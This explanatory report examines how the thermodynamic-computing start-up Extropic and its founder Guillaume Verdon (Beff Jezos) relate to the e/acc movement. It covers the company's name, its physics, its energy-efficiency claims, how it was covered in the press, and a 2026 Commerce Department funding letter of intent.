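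McCourt wants computers efficient enough for everyone to use AI, and he expects such widespread use to require much more energy production. Someone who agrees with Verdon about e/acc could hold both views, and so could someone who thinks governments should test every powerful model before its release.

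## How closely does Extropic's pitch follow e/acc, and what have observers made of it?

Verdon tends to merge the origins of Extropic and e/acc. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman worried that someone with an army of bots could start a revolution from a basement. Verdon answered that "technically, e/acc was started in a basement", and explained that he had left Google, moved in with his parents and bought about $100,000 of graphics processors. Most people would call that the founding of Extropic. The two origins are easy to confuse because their dates are close. Hemmadi (2026), in *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips*, dates the company's founding to June 2022, between Jezos's announcement of e/acc in May and the *Notes* in July.

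He separated them more carefully on First Principles in March 2024, where he spoke of his "dual identities". He said the cultural movement was great but the chip mattered more to him. But he also said Extropic was publishing its ideas in the ethos of "our techno-optimistic thinking" and that he hoped the universe would reward it.

### The name

The word "extropy" is decades older than Extropic or e/acc. Max More and other Californian futurists popularised it from 1988 as a playful opposite of entropy, meaning intelligence, order and the capacity to improve. The extropians' principles included boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and spontaneous order, all of which resemble e/acc slogans.

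The company began as Qyber, so someone must have chosen the name Extropic deliberately. But Verdon did not mention the extropians when he introduced it on First Principles, and a physicist who builds machines that use noise has an obvious reason to like a word that plays on entropy.

Commentators link Verdon to the extropians indirectly. The philosopher Émile Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies running from transhumanism to longtermism, and the first E stands for extropianism. In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres argues that almost everyone in this family thinks either that a successor species should replace humanity or that it doesn't much matter whether humans survive once the successors arrive, or holds a view somewhere in between. Torres then summarises the thinking of several Silicon Valley figures, including Verdon.

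The second view fits the *Notes* fairly well, since Jezos and Bayeslord say they have no special allegiance to biological life. It fits Verdon's later remarks less well. He told Fridman that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI that has no tie to biology, and that those who refuse would "get left behind".

The word "substrate" connects the company to the movement better than the name does. The *Notes* use it for whatever intelligence runs on, and Extropic was still describing its goal in September 2026 as "the ultimate physical substrate for intelligence". Chip engineers use the word too, so this could be a coincidence, but Verdon gave Fridman a philosophical reason for building such a substrate. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because it treats human intelligence as the standard. He thinks human minds are one point in a very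 large space of possible minds, no more central than the Earth is in the universe, and that AI inspired by physics could explore more of that space. The company itself made a more modest argument in its summer 2026 announcement, citing biological intelligence as proof that computers can be far more efficient (Extropic, 2026).

### Two kinds of thermodynamics

Verdon draws the link to thermodynamics himself, and told Fridman that it had been a "synergy between my two identities". He had studied the very small, which quantum mechanics describes, and the very large, and came to think he had missed the scale in between, where proteins, gases and living things constantly fluctuate. Towards the end of his time at Alphabet, he wanted to build a computer based on the physics of that scale. He also wanted to try applying the same ideas to societies and economies, and opened an anonymous account to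 do so.

Posting as Jezos, he put this more grandly: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Reason quoted the post at the top of its interview with him. He told Fridman that the talk of a god was playful and came without "ceremony and robes".

The company and the movement rely on different results from thermodynamics, though. Extropic's chip depends on the physics of systems that have settled into equilibrium, while the theorem in the *Notes* concerns systems driven from outside, such as a cell taking in food. An engineer also chooses the energies on the chip so that the likely states are the ones they want, whereas nobody sets the energies of a civilisation. A working chip is therefore no evidence for the way Jezos uses the theorem.

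### More intelligence per watt

Extropic's pitch seems to conflict with e/acc on heat. The company sells a chip on the promise that it will dissipate less heat, although Verdon thinks the universe favours whatever dissipates more.

Extropic offers a way to reconcile them in its July 2026 announcement, which defines a nation's "total intelligence production" as the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt. E/acc has mostly been about generating more watts, and Verdon talks about climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can harness. Extropic works on getting more intelligence per watt and leaves power generation to what it calls an American nuclear renaissance.

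A more efficient chip could raise or lower total energy use, depending on how much demand grows as AI gets cheaper. Suppose the price of AI falls in proportion to the energy it needs, and demand has a price elasticity of ε. If efficiency improves by a factor of η, total energy use changes by a factor of η^(ε−1). With the 10,000-fold saving that Extropic advertises, energy use would rise 100-fold if ε were 1.5 and fall 100-fold if it were 0.5. Energy is only part of what AI costs, so real prices would fall by less and energy use would be more likely to drop. An e/acc supporter has to hope that energy use rises, though an environmentalist could buy the same chip hoping that it falls.

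Extropic does not connect its efficiency target to e/acc. Hemmadi makes the connection in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, writing that cheaper computing would contribute to the movement's goal. That is true, but Nvidia's processors also contribute to that goal by making computing cheaper.

### Inevitability

McCourt called Extropic "a little bit inevitable" because transistors become noisy as they shrink. Verdon says the universe is "biased towards certain futures". The two claims sound alike, but McCourt did not link his to e/acc. His claim is also much easier to test, since Verdon gives no date by which his own should come true. McCourt would be wrong if chip makers got through several more generations of transistors without using anything like Extropic's methods.

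Verdon applies one idea from the movement, "hyperstition", to Extropic. He uses the word for a belief that helps to make itself true. He told Fridman that pessimism about technology works this way, which is why he wanted to spread optimism instead. On First Principles, he said the Extropic team was on a mission to save the world and "we kind of hyperstition this". The idea makes some sense, since a start-up that sounds confident finds it easier to hire engineers and raise money, but belief can't change the physics that determines how noisy transistors are.

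### Marketing, mission or just a chip?

Deep Tech Week's *Gil Verdon* gives the bluntest version of the marketing theory, saying Verdon "leveraged his viral persona", but it is an unsigned biography on an events site and a weak source. His public appearances are better evidence. OODA Loop's *Guillaume Verdon on the innovation of Thermodynamic Computing and the e/acc Movement* covers a conference talk at which the host introduced him as e/acc's founder and he argued for faster innovation despite regulatory obstacles. On Twitter, Jezos described the company as an "AI Manhattan Project" and joked, "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it."

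Guillaume Verdon was still using both his own name and his pseudonym, Beff Jezos, in 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast debate from March, has the pseudonym in its title and Extropic in its description. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, represented d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, whose supporters want progress but think that careless progress risks losing control. The debate ran for more than an hour and a half and covered both the company's subject and the movement's, with separate segments on thermodynamics, on entropy and civilisation, and on open hardware. The venture capital firm behind the podcast, a16z, reposted it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), billing him as Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, and leaving out the pseudonym.

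The marketing theory explains how Verdon uses e/acc now better than why he started it. For its first year and a half, the Jezos account could do little to sell Extropic because the public did not know that Jezos ran the company.

Other observers see the chip as the ideology put into practice. In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova describes e/acc as a creed for people who build things. She never names Extropic, but she tells how Jezos quit a large technology company in disgust and took out a personal loan to start his own. He said he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". Verdon similarly told Fridman that founding a company is a better way to change the world than pressuring politicians or starting a nonprofit, because a profitable company sustains itself while a nonprofit stops working when its money runs out.

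On this view, Extropic puts e/acc into practice, but so does nearly everything else. Asparouhova quotes an anonymous poster who counts building a family as e/acc. The more specific claim is that Extropic's chips could reduce a few large companies' control over AI. Ashlee Vance interviewed Verdon about the hardware, e/acc and decentralised AI in one episode of his podcast, Core Memory. Vance enjoyed the conversation but warned in the notes that, with Extropic at such an early stage, much of the fervour rested on "prognostication and hope". Extropic's plans support that caution. The company is working on racks of connected chips and on access over the internet, which is roughly how people rent AI computing today. The decentralisation Verdon wants would need many independent owners.

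Engineers and trade reporters mostly ignore the ideology. The Decoder's *Startup Extropic plans to revolutionize AI hardware* follows the company's comparison with living cells, where chemical reactions process information and random fluctuations matter more as the number of molecules falls. In Communications of the ACM, Verdon himself talks like a chip executive, predicting that the first commercial systems will combine conventional processors with thermodynamic modules. Crooks, the physicist whose theorem the *Notes* rely on, says in the same article that matching algorithms to hardware is difficult, especially because each new device tends to change the noise.

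The New York Times has paid more attention to the movement as a social scene. Kevin Roose's *The Automation Race* opens in a San Francisco nightclub, where hundreds of AI enthusiasts danced to a set by the musician Grimes a few hours after a nearby OpenAI event. His column defines e/acc as a demand for AI with "no guardrails or gatekeepers", according to *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023). His colleague Ezra Klein objected to the manner of such futurists, warning that treating society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth (Fortune, 2023).

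McCourt is a minor figure in this coverage. Verdon mentioned him to Fridman while listing the team's engineering experience, but Asparouhova and Hemmadi do not mention him. Nobody quoted here calls him a supporter of e/acc.

### The Commerce Department deal

On 29 July 2026, Extropic announced that it had signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $75 million, more than five times its 2023 seed round. Verdon said he was proud to partner with the Trump administration and promised to "help return the United States to compute dominance".

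Extropic plans to use the money to bring its first clusters of Z1 chips online, test them on generative AI, and develop the equipment that controls and connects them. It would also design a successor, Z1.5, to be made at an American foundry. The letter is non-binding. The two sides still have to negotiate final terms, and the funding depends on Extropic meeting project milestones, so Hemmadi's headline that the company "gets" the money was premature.

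Six other semiconductor companies signed letters at the same time, for $874 million in all, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, from the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As a condition of the money, the government will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company, though NIST gave no percentages.

Extropic's announcement doesn't mention the stake, e/acc or McCourt. Verdon does talk about "exponential acceleration", with energy as its "binding constraint", but the word "acceleration" alone is weak evidence of a link to e/acc. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language about all seven companies, including one that makes systems for spotting counterfeit components, when he said the administration was "accelerating America's innovation engine".

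The deal, through which Verdon hopes to receive government money, fits poorly with what he told Fridman in 2023. He called for a separation of AI and state, feared that officials and the big AI companies would grow so close that they formed a "government backed AI cartel", and preferred capitalism to "giving all our money to the government".

Some of this is more defensible than it looks. The cartel he feared consisted of the leading companies, and Extropic is a small challenger to Nvidia. He had also complained that AI hardware depended on single points of failure such as TSMC in Taiwan. Extropic's chips can be made with older processes, for which American factories have spare capacity, and the company has tested versions of its prototype from two factories. An American-made Z1.5 would reduce that dependence.

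In its announcement, Extropic instead appeals to history, calling the deal a replay of the playbook that built Silicon Valley, when federal programmes bought the first integrated circuits. This is a good precedent for government contracts and research grants, but a weaker one for equity, because the Pentagon and NASA were mainly customers of the early chip makers. A government that owns shares in a company profits when that company does well, and it also writes the export controls and decides which chips its agencies buy. Verdon had warned Fridman about this kind of "correlated interest". A non-controlling stake limits what officials can order Extropic to do. The milestones may give them more influence than the shares, since a start-up that needs the next payment has a strong reason to keep the department happy.

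Government shareholdings were already controversial in Silicon Valley. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reported in June that David Sacks, who had led AI policy in the Trump White House, was attacking Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public stakes in AI companies and warning against nationalisation. President Trump was also considering public stakes at the time. Neither Verdon nor his critics seem to have publicly discussed how a federal shareholding fits a movement that opposes central control. Hemmadi's report on the deal mentions e/acc but not the stake.
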